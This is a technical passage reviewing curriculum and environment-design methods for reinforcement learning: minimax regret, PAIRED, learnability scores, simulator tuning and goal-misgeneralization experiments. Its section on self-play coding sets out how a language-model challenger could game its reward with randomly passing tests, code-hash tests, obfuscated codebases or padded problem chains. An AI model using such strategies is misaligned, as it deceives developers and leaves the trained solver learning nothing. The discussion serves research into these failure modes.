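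Domain randomization, which draws tasks at random, also keeps the mix of tasks the same as the agent improves. Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design as an alternative. The developer specifies only what can vary, such as wall positions, and an automatic outer loop chooses the settings that suit the current agent. That choice requires a score for each candidate task. Let $\theta$ be a candidate task and $J_\theta(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ on it.

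### Choosing the tasks the agent fails

An outer loop could choose the tasks on which the agent gets the lowest return, since an agent that does well on its worst task does well on all of them. This rule favors impossible tasks, because no other task yields a lower return. A maze builder that follows it learns to wall off the goal, and a program that writes bugs could make a task impossible by including two tests that contradict each other. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an opponent that could push its joints. When they lifted the cap on the opponent's strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

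The rule also ranks finished policies badly. Suppose policy A earns 0 on each of two tasks, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. The rule ranks A higher because its worst result is 0 rather than −1, even though B succeeds wherever success is possible.

Averaging over tasks has a different flaw, which is that it can favor a policy that fails completely on a solvable task over one that succeeds on every task. Suppose a steady policy earns 75, which counts as a success, on each of five tasks. Each of five uneven policies earns 0 on a different task and 100 on the other four. The uneven policies average 80, so they rank above the steady one. Giving the tasks different weights doesn't help, because under any weights at least one of the uneven policies averages 80 or more.

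### Minimax regret and its guarantee

Regret compares the agent with the best policy for the same task:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_\theta(\pi') - J_\theta(\pi).$$

It is zero on a task the agent has mastered, and also on an impossible task, where the best policy does no better than the agent. A minimax-regret policy makes its largest regret over all tasks as small as possible:

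$$\pi_{\mathrm{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for decisions with unknown probabilities. In the two-task example, A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1. In the five-task example, the steady policy's largest regret is 25 and each uneven policy's is 100. In both examples, the rule picks the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

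Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds on every solvable task, any minimax-regret policy does too, provided that the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure exceeds the spread of rewards within either group. The fully successful policy always has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails a solvable task has regret at least as large as the gap on that task.

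The result is less informative about agents that act at random. An agent that picks one of the five uneven policies at random averages 80 on every task, so its largest regret is 20. The minimax-regret rule ranks it above the steady policy, even though it fails outright one time in five. If "success" means an average return of at least 75, the theorem still holds for this agent, but few developers would want it.

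To find a minimax-regret policy, Dennis and colleagues train three programs together in a method they call PAIRED. A generator builds a task. The protagonist, the agent the developer wants to train, attempts it several times, and so does a second agent, the antagonist. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The generator gets no reward for an impossible task, since both agents fail. If the agents also get a bonus for speed, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the tasks should get harder gradually.

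The guarantee for PAIRED applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It also requires that the generator and the antagonist couldn't do better by changing their strategies together. Without this second condition, the game can settle into an equilibrium where the protagonist learns nothing useful. Suppose the generator builds only mazes with no route to the goal, and both agents stand still. Neither agent gains by moving, because the maze is impossible. The generator gains nothing by opening a route, because the antagonist wouldn't take it. The situation would improve only if the generator opened a route and the antagonist began to take it. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, and the antagonist may do poorly.

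Real training may not reach any equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider an equilibrium unlikely when both the agent and the generator are neural networks, because no general theory guarantees that two networks trained against each other will converge. In their alternative, the outer loop only adjusts the probabilities of tasks on a fixed list, with a bonus for spreading probability across the tasks. They prove that if the outer loop learns much faster than the agent, this process converges to a point where neither side can gain much by a small change. A much better policy may still exist further away. In their experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because the method worked better without them.

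### Estimating an unknown optimum

In practice, regret is always an estimate, because computing it exactly requires the best policy for each task, and a developer who already had those policies would have little need to train an agent. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return. If a task is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, this estimate is zero, and the outer loop does not select the task.

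The estimate can also be too high. Suppose every attempt has a 50% chance of success, whatever the agent does. No policy can do better than that, so the true regret is zero. But the best of eight attempts by the antagonist is almost certainly a success, while the protagonist's average is about 0.5, so the estimated regret stays at about 0.5 however long the agents train.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes two common estimates of regret that don't need a second agent. One subtracts the agent's prediction of its return from the highest return it has ever had on the task. The other averages the amounts by which results exceeded the prediction, counting results below it as zero. Both stay positive on a task that depends on luck, for the same reason PAIRED's estimate does. In the paper's measurements, such estimates followed the agent's success rate more closely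 than its regret.

### Regret that no learning can reduce

Better estimates would not solve the whole problem, because even exact regret can mislead. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. Each maze has a policy that always gets 1. An agent that goes each way half the time averages 0, so its regret is 1 on both mazes. If it favours one side, its regret on the other maze rises above 1. No amount of learning can therefore bring the largest regret below 1.

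The outer loop can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9. The outer loop therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where regret is higher, and the agent never trains on the mazes it could learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The minimax-regret guarantee doesn't prevent it, because a policy that guesses in the T-mazes and never solves an ordinary maze already has the lowest possible maximum regret.

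One test of the argument used a game with 64 levers and computed regret exactly. The one correct lever gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −1. The outer loop can either show the agent which lever is correct or hide it, and hiding it multiplies both rewards by ten. An agent that guesses when the correct lever is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret cannot exceed 2 when the lever is shown. The outer loop therefore hid the correct lever almost every time, and the trained agent did poorly even on tasks that showed it.

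Beukman and colleagues repair this by playing the game in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy and records which tasks the outer loop settled on. The method then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those tasks, removes the tasks, and plays again over the rest. In the maze example, it freezes the agent's guess at the T-junction after the first round and trains the agent on ordinary mazes in the second. They prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier tasks unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining ones. In the lever game, the repaired method found the visible lever every time.

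This still requires an equilibrium in every round and a way to know which situations can arise on which tasks. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to contain irreducible regret. They say stagnation has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, because in many of them one policy could do well on every task, and because estimates of regret were crude. They therefore expect stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve.

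The date task with an unstated convention can contain the same trap. Suppose half the projects count both end days and half count only one. For each project, some program passes every time, but an agent that can't tell the projects apart passes half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5.

### The learnability score and the coin toss

The learnability score, $p(1-p)$, uses only the agent's solve rate $p$ on a task, so it doesn't require knowing the optimal policy. Rutherford and colleagues justify it for tasks that give reward only for reaching a goal. In these tasks, $p$ is the chance that the agent has a successful attempt to learn from, and $1-p$ is the most it could still improve, so their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. By default, their method runs the agent on 5,000 random tasks, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of each training batch from those.

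An outer loop sees only a sample of attempts. If the agent makes $G$ independent attempts and succeeds in $k$ of them, the observed solve rate is $s=k/G$, with mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/G$. An outer loop that uses $s(1-s)$ as its reward therefore gets, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)] = \mathbb{E}[s]-\mathbb{E}[s^2] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{G}\right) = p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right).$$

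The factor $1-1/G$ is the same for every task, so using few attempts lowers all the expected scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The expected score is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it is $0.25 \times 0.875 \approx 0.219$ for $G=8$.

If the date task also had a test that passed or failed at random with equal probability, regardless of the code, an agent that always repaired the function correctly would have a solve rate of one half, and the task would get the maximum score of 0.219. A real bug that the agent fixes 30% of the time, and could learn to fix every time, scores only 0.184. Once the agent fixes the real bug 95% of the time, that score falls to 0.042, while the task with the random test still scores 0.219.

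The inner loop gets no useful signal from such a task. When four of eight attempts pass, Group Relative Policy Optimization gives the passing attempts a weight of +1 and the failing ones −1, even though the two groups differ only by luck. The resulting updates cancel out over many attempts, but each one adds noise to training and takes as much computation as a useful update.

Coin tosses also make up a larger share of the selected tasks as training goes on. Suppose a pool of 1,000 tasks contains 20 coin tosses. Early on, 300 real tasks may have solve rates near one half, so coin tosses are about 6% of the top-scoring group. When only ten real tasks remain near one half, coin tosses are two thirds of the group.

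The flaw is the claim that $1-p$ measures room for improvement, which is true only if perfect performance is possible. The original score doesn't assume this. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) derives it as $p(p^*-p)$ from two simple models of learning, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's solve rate. Guessing a coin toss has $p^*=p=\tfrac12$, so it scores zero. Rutherford and colleagues' version is the special case $p^*=1$. For a task that gives a reward of 1 for success, $p^*-p$ is the regret, so the original score is regret multiplied by the solve rate, and it again depends on the unknown optimum.

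Monette and colleagues note that the learnability score applies only to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, and they extend it to other deterministic tasks by using the variance of the agent's returns. Requiring tasks to be deterministic excludes the random test but not the date projects with an unstated convention, because their tests are all deterministic and only the agent's guess varies.

The table compares the scores on five hypothetical date tasks. The agent has half learned the rule for century years and would gain most from practising it.

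| Task | Best solve rate $p^*$ | Agent's solve rate $p$ | Failure rate $1-p$ | Regret $p^*-p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $p(p^*-p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered bug | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Century-year rule | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Contradictory tests | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random test | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unstated convention | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

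Each of the four scores ranks some useless task above the century-year rule. The failure rate favours the contradictory tests, and regret favours the unstated convention. Selecting by regret would have picked the century-year task earlier in training, when the agent solved it only 30% of the time and its regret on that task was 0.70.

### A challenger that writes the tasks

A fixed pool contains only so many coin-toss tasks, which limits the damage they do. The danger grows when a language model writes the tasks and the score is its reward, because training then makes high-scoring tasks more common. Wei, Sun and colleagues train one language model in two roles in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026). The model plants a bug in a real repository as the challenger, then tries to repair it as the solver. An appendix analyses what a very capable challenger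 would do.

The challenger's reward depends on the share $s$ of the solver's repair attempts that succeed. A bug that fails the automatic validity checks earns −1. A valid bug earns −0.8 if no attempt or every attempt succeeds, and $1-1.8s$ otherwise. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that the solver fixes at least once but only rarely.

With a finite number of attempts, the challenger can't aim for a solve rate just above zero. If the true rate is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. The expected reward for a valid bug works out at

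$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\left[\,p + (1-p)^G\,\right].$$

The average of $1-1.8s$ is $1-1.8p$, and the last term accounts for the loss of 1.8 when every attempt fails. For $G=8$, the maximum is about 0.37, at a solve rate of 0.26. Wei and colleagues estimated the best rate from a graph as around 0.2. With 64 attempts, the best rate would be about 0.06. The size of the penalty, 0.8 in their system, does not affect the best rate.

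A challenger that finds a learnable bug at this solve rate earns the maximum reward only until the solver improves. It can keep earning the maximum by controlling the solve rate directly, most simply with a test that passes at random with the desired probability. If the developer forbids randomness, the test can instead use a pseudo-random number computed from the text of the submitted code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail arbitrarily. If the original code has to pass, the test can check for that code and always pass it.

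Fixing the tests in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. The challenger could put the random failure in the program itself and rewrite the whole codebase so obscurely that the solver can't find it. The solver could still lower its own success rate but has no reason to, so its best response is to leave the code alone. Wei and colleagues conclude that this strategy is hard to rule out in principle as long as the challenger can write arbitrary programs.

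The challenger needs different abilities for each of these strategies. Using a random test takes hardly any skill, but the challenger must be free to influence the result. In Wei and colleagues' system, the challenger can't alter the tests used to grade a repair, because the system restores the original test files before grading. But the challenger writes the script that runs those tests and the program that reads their output. Deriving the result from the code's text takes knowledge of the checks and some planning. To hide a fault throughout a codebase, the challenger must be able to obscure code better than the solver can read it, although both roles use the same model in their system.

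Wei and colleagues add that a challenger unaware of its own situation might never design such strategies, even if it were superintelligent. But the simplest strategy may arise without being designed. If a planted bug happens to make a test unreliable and earns a high reward, reinforcement learning will make similar bugs more likely.

A challenger doesn't need unusual freedom or much intelligence to vary only one setting. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can keep the solve rate constant by adding digits as the solver improves. It can also chain problems together so that the solver has to get all of them right. If the solver passes each problem 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. The rate stays about the same with a chain of 13 when the solver reaches 90% per problem, and with a chain of 26 at 95%. The solver learns only about one narrow kind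 of problem and eventually stops improving. Wei and colleagues point out that this strategy also works in systems where the challenger has far fewer possible actions. It is the most plausible of their strategies for present models, since it requires no deception and every individual task is legitimate.

They therefore propose to limit the self-play. In chess or go, each side can gain only at the other's expense, so more self-play should make a program stronger. In the challenger-solver game, however, the challenger can reach its best reward while the solver learns nothing. They would base the tasks on large and varied real data, such as many repositories, and keep the challenger close to the strategy in its initial instructions. The challenger can still learn to pass the validity checks and to judge difficulty roughly.

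They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps seeing human language. Part of their argument comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Perfect players accept any positive offer, but people often refuse unfair ones, so practice against perfect players prepares a model poorly for dealing with people.

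This advice conflicts with the theory of minimax regret, whose guarantee holds only once the game has reached equilibrium. In the challenger-solver game, the developer has to avoid equilibrium. The appendix gives no measure of when the challenger has drifted too far from its instructions, so the developer has to judge by reading the tasks or testing the solver on something else.

### Accurate simulators that train poor policies

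For robots, the environment is often a simulator, and developers usually choose its settings by how accurately it predicts the real world, which is another proxy. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study the resulting objective mismatch in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*. The most accurate simulator of a given kind may not train the best policy.

A hypothetical delivery robot must arrive within 12 minutes. Route A always takes 11 minutes. Route B takes 5 minutes nine times in ten and 50 minutes otherwise, an average of 9.5. The robot trains in a simulator that can store only one travel time per route, and its reward favours faster arrival. The stored times with the smallest squared error are 11 and 9.5 minutes. With those times, the robot learns to take route B and misses one deadline in ten. Changing B's time to 13 minutes makes the simulator less accurate,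 but the robot then learns to take route A and is always on time. More data about travel times wouldn't help, because the fitting procedure doesn't use the deadline.

Anand and colleagues instead choose the simulator's parameters by the real-world return of the policy that the simulator trains. Let $\phi$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\theta$ now for the simulator's, such as the mass of a drone:

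$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\theta}\, J_{\text{real}}\big(\pi_{\phi^{*}(\theta)}\big), \qquad \phi^{*}(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\phi}\, J_{\text{sim},\theta}(\pi_\phi).$$

This has the same form as the two loops of environment design, except that the outer score $S$ is now the target $T$ itself.

To adjust $\theta$, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in the simulator would change the trained policy. Training in the simulator stops where the gradient of the simulated return, $g(\phi,\theta)$, is zero. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $\phi$ has to shift so that the gradient is zero again, and the implicit function theorem gives the size of the shift:

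$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}.$$

The method then runs the policy in the real world to estimate how a change in $\phi$ affects the real return, and combines the two effects to improve $\theta$. Anand and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy doesn't have to finish training before each adjustment if it learns faster than the simulator changes.

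The demonstration uses a simulated quadcopter that has to hover at a given point. The training simulator started with half the correct mass, and the policy trained in it settled away from the goal. After the outer loop adjusted the simulator, the policy performed almost optimally, even though the simulator's mass was still wrong. The "real world" in this test was a second copy of the simulator with the correct mass, so the result illustrates the principle but doesn't show that the method works on a physical drone.

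When several simulators train equally good policies, Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate one. They note that the method finds only a local optimum, can't succeed if no setting of the simulator trains a good policy, and requires the simulator's behaviour to vary smoothly with its parameters. The behaviour of a repository with a test suite doesn't vary smoothly, so a coding environment would need another way to search.

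Above all, the outer loop needs real-world returns each time it adjusts the environment. A drone's distance from its goal is easy to measure, but to apply the same idea to a coding environment, a developer would have to train an agent on each version and measure how much it helps working programmers. The agent's honesty about failed repairs, like any disposition, would be even harder to measure. Any easier measurement used in place of these would itself be a proxy.

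## Experiments in small simulated worlds

In a maze, a short program can find the best route to the goal, so an experimenter can calculate an agent's regret exactly and compare it with the estimate the outer loop uses. Experiments of this kind have shown that the common estimates are poor, and that a poor estimate can leave an agent with the wrong goal as well as less skill. Developers can't make the same comparison for coding tasks, because they can't compute how much each candidate task would add to an agent's usefulness.

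### Two estimates of regret

PAIRED trains a generator to build tasks, but most later methods select from randomly generated tasks, which researchers in this field call levels. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores each one, keeps those with the highest scores and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also creates new levels by making small random changes to the ones it keeps. The score is meant to be regret, and Rutherford and colleagues examined the two most widely used estimates of it.

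Both rely on $V(o_t)$, the agent's own prediction at step $t$ of the reward still to come, given its observation $o_t$. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares these predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far results exceed predictions:

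$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big), \qquad \delta_k = R_k+\gamma V(o_{k+1})-V(o_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the surprise at step $k$, meaning the reward received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. The discount factor $\gamma$ and a second constant $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later surprises. The "max" discards any stretch that went worse than predicted.

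A simplified case shows how much these scores depend on the agent's predictions. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, there is no discounting, and the agent's prediction stays the same throughout an attempt. If the agent correctly predicts its own solve rate $p$, MaxMC equals $1-p$ on every level it has ever solved, which is the true regret if perfect play is possible. PVL averages $p(1-p)$, which is the learnability score, because a success beats the prediction by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$, while a failure counts as zero. Now suppose instead that all levels look alike to the agent, and it predicts 0.7 on each.

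| Level | True regret | MaxMC, accurate predictions | PVL, accurate predictions | MaxMC, always predicting 0.7 | PVL, always predicting 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Solved half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Solvable but never solved | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |

With the constant prediction, no level scores higher than the mastered one on either estimate, and the level with the most regret comes last.

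### What the estimates measured in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulator they built in which a wheeled robot has to cross an 11-by-11-metre area without hitting a wall. The robot senses distances only up to 6 metres, so it often can't tell one level from another. They ran the best agent that PLR with MaxMC had produced on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of solve rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared the average scores with its solve rate and with learnability.

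MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight positive one with solve rate. On solvable levels, regret falls as the solve rate rises, so an estimate of regret should correlate negatively with solve rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its values varied so much that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the estimates track success rate instead of regret. Their conclusion is slightly stronger than this test supports, since the test used a single trained agent and the correlations were small.

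Averaged over training, agents solved 84% to 97% of attempts on the levels stored by the older methods, PLR and ACCEL, and the median level had a solve rate of 95% or more. Mean learnability was 0.01 to 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. Agents were therefore spending most of their practice on levels they had mastered. The supply of levels made this worse. The random levels that Rutherford and colleagues drew for their own method had a median solve rate of 99%, so even random scores would have filled about half the store with mastered levels.

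They hypothesize that this happens because an agent with a limited view predicts its returns badly, as in the last two columns of the table. A separate experiment supports part of this explanation. Performance improved when they replaced MaxMC with learnability and kept the rest of PLR and ACCEL the same. MaxMC was therefore at least one cause of the poor results, though the experiment doesn't show why it was a poor score.

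### Sampling for learnability

Their replacement method, Sampling for Learnability, does not use the agent's predictions. It fills half of each training batch with the levels that score highest on $p(1-p)$. To measure $p$, it stops updating the agent and runs it for up to 2,000 steps on each candidate level. It then trains the agent for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels and replaces the kept levels with newly selected ones, since the agent has changed. For the robot tasks, the tuned version kept 100 levels instead of the default 1,000 and trained only on those. The kept levels had a mean solve rate of 59% and a mean learnability of 0.22. The extra runs add little time because they need no weight updates and the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel. A single-robot training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL, and Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer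 updates in that setting to compensate.

Researchers usually test such agents on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random levels, removed the unsolvable ones, and ran each agent ten times per level. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, such as the worst 1%, and counted only the second set of runs.

The repeat is needed because the selection effect that inflates the best of a hundred scores also deflates the worst ones. Suppose an agent solves every level 90% of the time. With ten attempts on each of 10,000 levels, the worst 100 levels would show a solve rate of about 58% through bad luck alone. New attempts on the same 100 levels would bring the figure back to about 90%.

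They compared the methods in four domains. With a single robot, all the methods did about equally well on average over the whole set of levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. With four robots sharing the space, the older methods did no better than random selection, and the new method beat them all. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods tied on the hand-designed test, but the new method won on the worst levels. It also beat PLR and random selection in XLand-Minigrid, where the agent has to work out the rules of each task and training draws on three million rule sets. In the single-robot and Minigrid domains, an ordinary average would have hidden most of the difference between a good curriculum and a poor one.

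### When true regret is available

Regret could still be the right target despite these results. Rutherford and colleagues also tried an ideal version of it in the single-robot task, scoring each level by its failure rate, $1-p$, and drawing only solvable levels. The robot's movements are deterministic, so the failure rate on a solvable level is close to the true regret. This was the only method that matched Sampling for Learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed test. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it ranked those levels first. The method therefore depended on a program that could filter out unsolvable levels, and developers of coding tasks have no such program.

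They also varied the shape of the learnability score, keeping it at zero for levels the agent always or never solves. Moving the peak from a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best result in the robot task, while moving it to 0.99 gave a poor one. A rule that gave the same score to every level with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than $p(1-p)$ but still beat all the older methods on the robot task and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain therefore came from dropping levels the agent always or never solves.

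The best shape also depended on the domain. With the robot, a score that favours hard levels did as well as $p(1-p)$, while one that favours easy levels did much worse. In XLand-Minigrid, the score favouring hard levels did poorly and the one favouring easy levels came closest to $p(1-p)$. Learnability, $p(1-p)$, was the most consistent across the two domains, which is a reason to start with it, but the results don't establish that a solve rate of one half is the right target for other kinds of task.

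### Scores proposed since 2024

One response to the failure of the estimates has been to improve them. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, split regret at a single step into an error in the estimated value of the current state, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. PVL addresses only the first of these. The third depends partly on how well the agent can predict what its actions will do, so they train a second network to predict the next observation and add its average error to the score:

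$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \text{PVL} + w \cdot \text{prediction error}.$$

They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a suitable weight $w$ reduces the upper bound on the estimate's error. This doesn't guarantee a smaller error on any given level. Prediction error also stays high where the next observation is random, so the new term can reward the same randomness that distorts the learnability measure.

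On 12 Minigrid mazes that the agents had not trained on, TRACED reached a mean solve rate of 66% after 10,000 updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL. A version of PLR reached 65%, but only after 20,000 updates. On the four-robot task, TRACED performed about as well as Sampling for Learnability, though that test used three runs per method and about a fifth of the original training. Better estimates may therefore make regret as useful as learnability, but success in new mazes is only indirect evidence that an estimate is closer to true regret.

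Cho and colleagues also add a term called co-learnability, which scores a level by how much estimated regret falls, on average, on the levels the agent practises next. Every level chosen in the same step gets the same co-learnability score, even if it didn't help, because separating their effects would take too much computing. Adding co-learnability alone to ACCEL lowered the mean solve rate on the same mazes from 49% to 40%. Adding prediction error alone raised it to 65%, and adding both raised it to 70%.

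Co-learnability roughly approximates a more direct measure, which scores a training level by how much practice on it improves the agent on a fixed set of validation levels. A coin toss would score about zero, because practising it doesn't help elsewhere. Measuring this accurately would require a separate training run for every candidate level. The validation levels would also become part of the outer loop, so they could no longer serve as a held-out test. Rutherford and colleagues mention, among related work, a variant that needs less computation. It extends the proximal curriculum by favouring learnable tasks that resemble learnable tasks from the target set, but the developer must know the target set in advance.

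Monette and colleagues used gradient steps to adjust the level probabilities, with the variance of returns as the score, and beat earlier methods in two of three environments. Their proof of convergence covers scores like regret, where any gain for the outer loop is a loss for the agent. Learnability doesn't meet this condition, because when an agent's solve rate rises from 10% to 50%, both its return and the outer loop's score go up. They leave the theory of that case to later work, so learnability still lacks a convergence guarantee, even though it has done best in practice.

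### Rare levels and the wrong goal

In all these experiments, a bad score made the agent less skilled. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether the choice of levels can also determine which goal the agent learns. In their main example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in nearly every training level. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, which the researchers call the proxy goal, although the grader never rewards it. The reward is correct throughout, and the fault is in the mix of levels.

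Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ for the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than $C$. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ during training and rises to $\beta$ afterward.

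Real training stops before reaching the exact optimum, so the theorems concern policies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Write $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ for the average intended return over the levels met during and after training. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy with

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \beta C,$$

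and this policy is optimal for the proxy goal after training. The proof builds a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of training levels have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which may be too little for training to correct. If all later levels are distinguishing with $C=0.9$, it then loses more than 0.9.

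Minimizing the worst-case regret excludes this policy. The agent is assumed to see the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level separately, and hence also on average over any mix:

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \varepsilon .$$

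Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible mix must have nearly minimal worst-case regret.

The two results do differ, but less sharply than they seem to side by side. The same $\varepsilon$ is much stricter as a limit on every level than as a limit on the average. Ordinary training also forces the agent towards the cheese if it goes on long enough, because an average regret of $\varepsilon$ over all training levels allows an average of at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on the distinguishing ones. With $\alpha$ at 1%, an overall average of 0.0001 allows at most 0.01 on the distinguishing levels. The first theorem also shows only that a misgeneralizing policy can pass, not that training will find one. Whether it does depends on which goals a network learns most easily, which the theorem doesn't cover.

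The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. The bound then grows by the difference between the lowest regret any policy can achieve on the worst mix of levels and the lowest it can achieve on the levels the agent meets later. This is regret stagnation again, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the same remedy, which is to refine the objective in rounds.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

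To test the theory, they built three environments on grids of 13 by 13 squares and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also ran tests with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. After training, they measured the agents' return on 256 distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly how common those levels had to be before an agent trained on randomly drawn levels learned the intended goal.

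| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a 2% share of distinguishing levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in another game, so the threshold varies with the task. It also depends on design choices. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, the agent's input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once, to make the wrong goal easier to learn.

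Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced random selection with PLR or ACCEL, each using one of two regret scores. The first score estimated regret as the highest return ever obtained on a level minus the agent's current average. The second replaced the highest obtained return with the best possible return, which a program calculated exactly. For Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

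In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas random selection at the same share produced mice that ran to the corner. As the theory describes, a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the outer loop selects those levels far more often than they occur in the supply. ACCEL with the exact score was the most robust method, and still learned the intended goal in all three environments when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

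Regret-based training still produced agents with the wrong goal in several cases. PLR can only replay levels that it has drawn, so it failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. When the supply had none, ACCEL also failed, because its edits in the main experiments could move walls but not the cheese. A variant of ACCEL that could also move the cheese learned the right goal even then. Some agents that did well overall still missed the cheese in a few positions when tested on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place.

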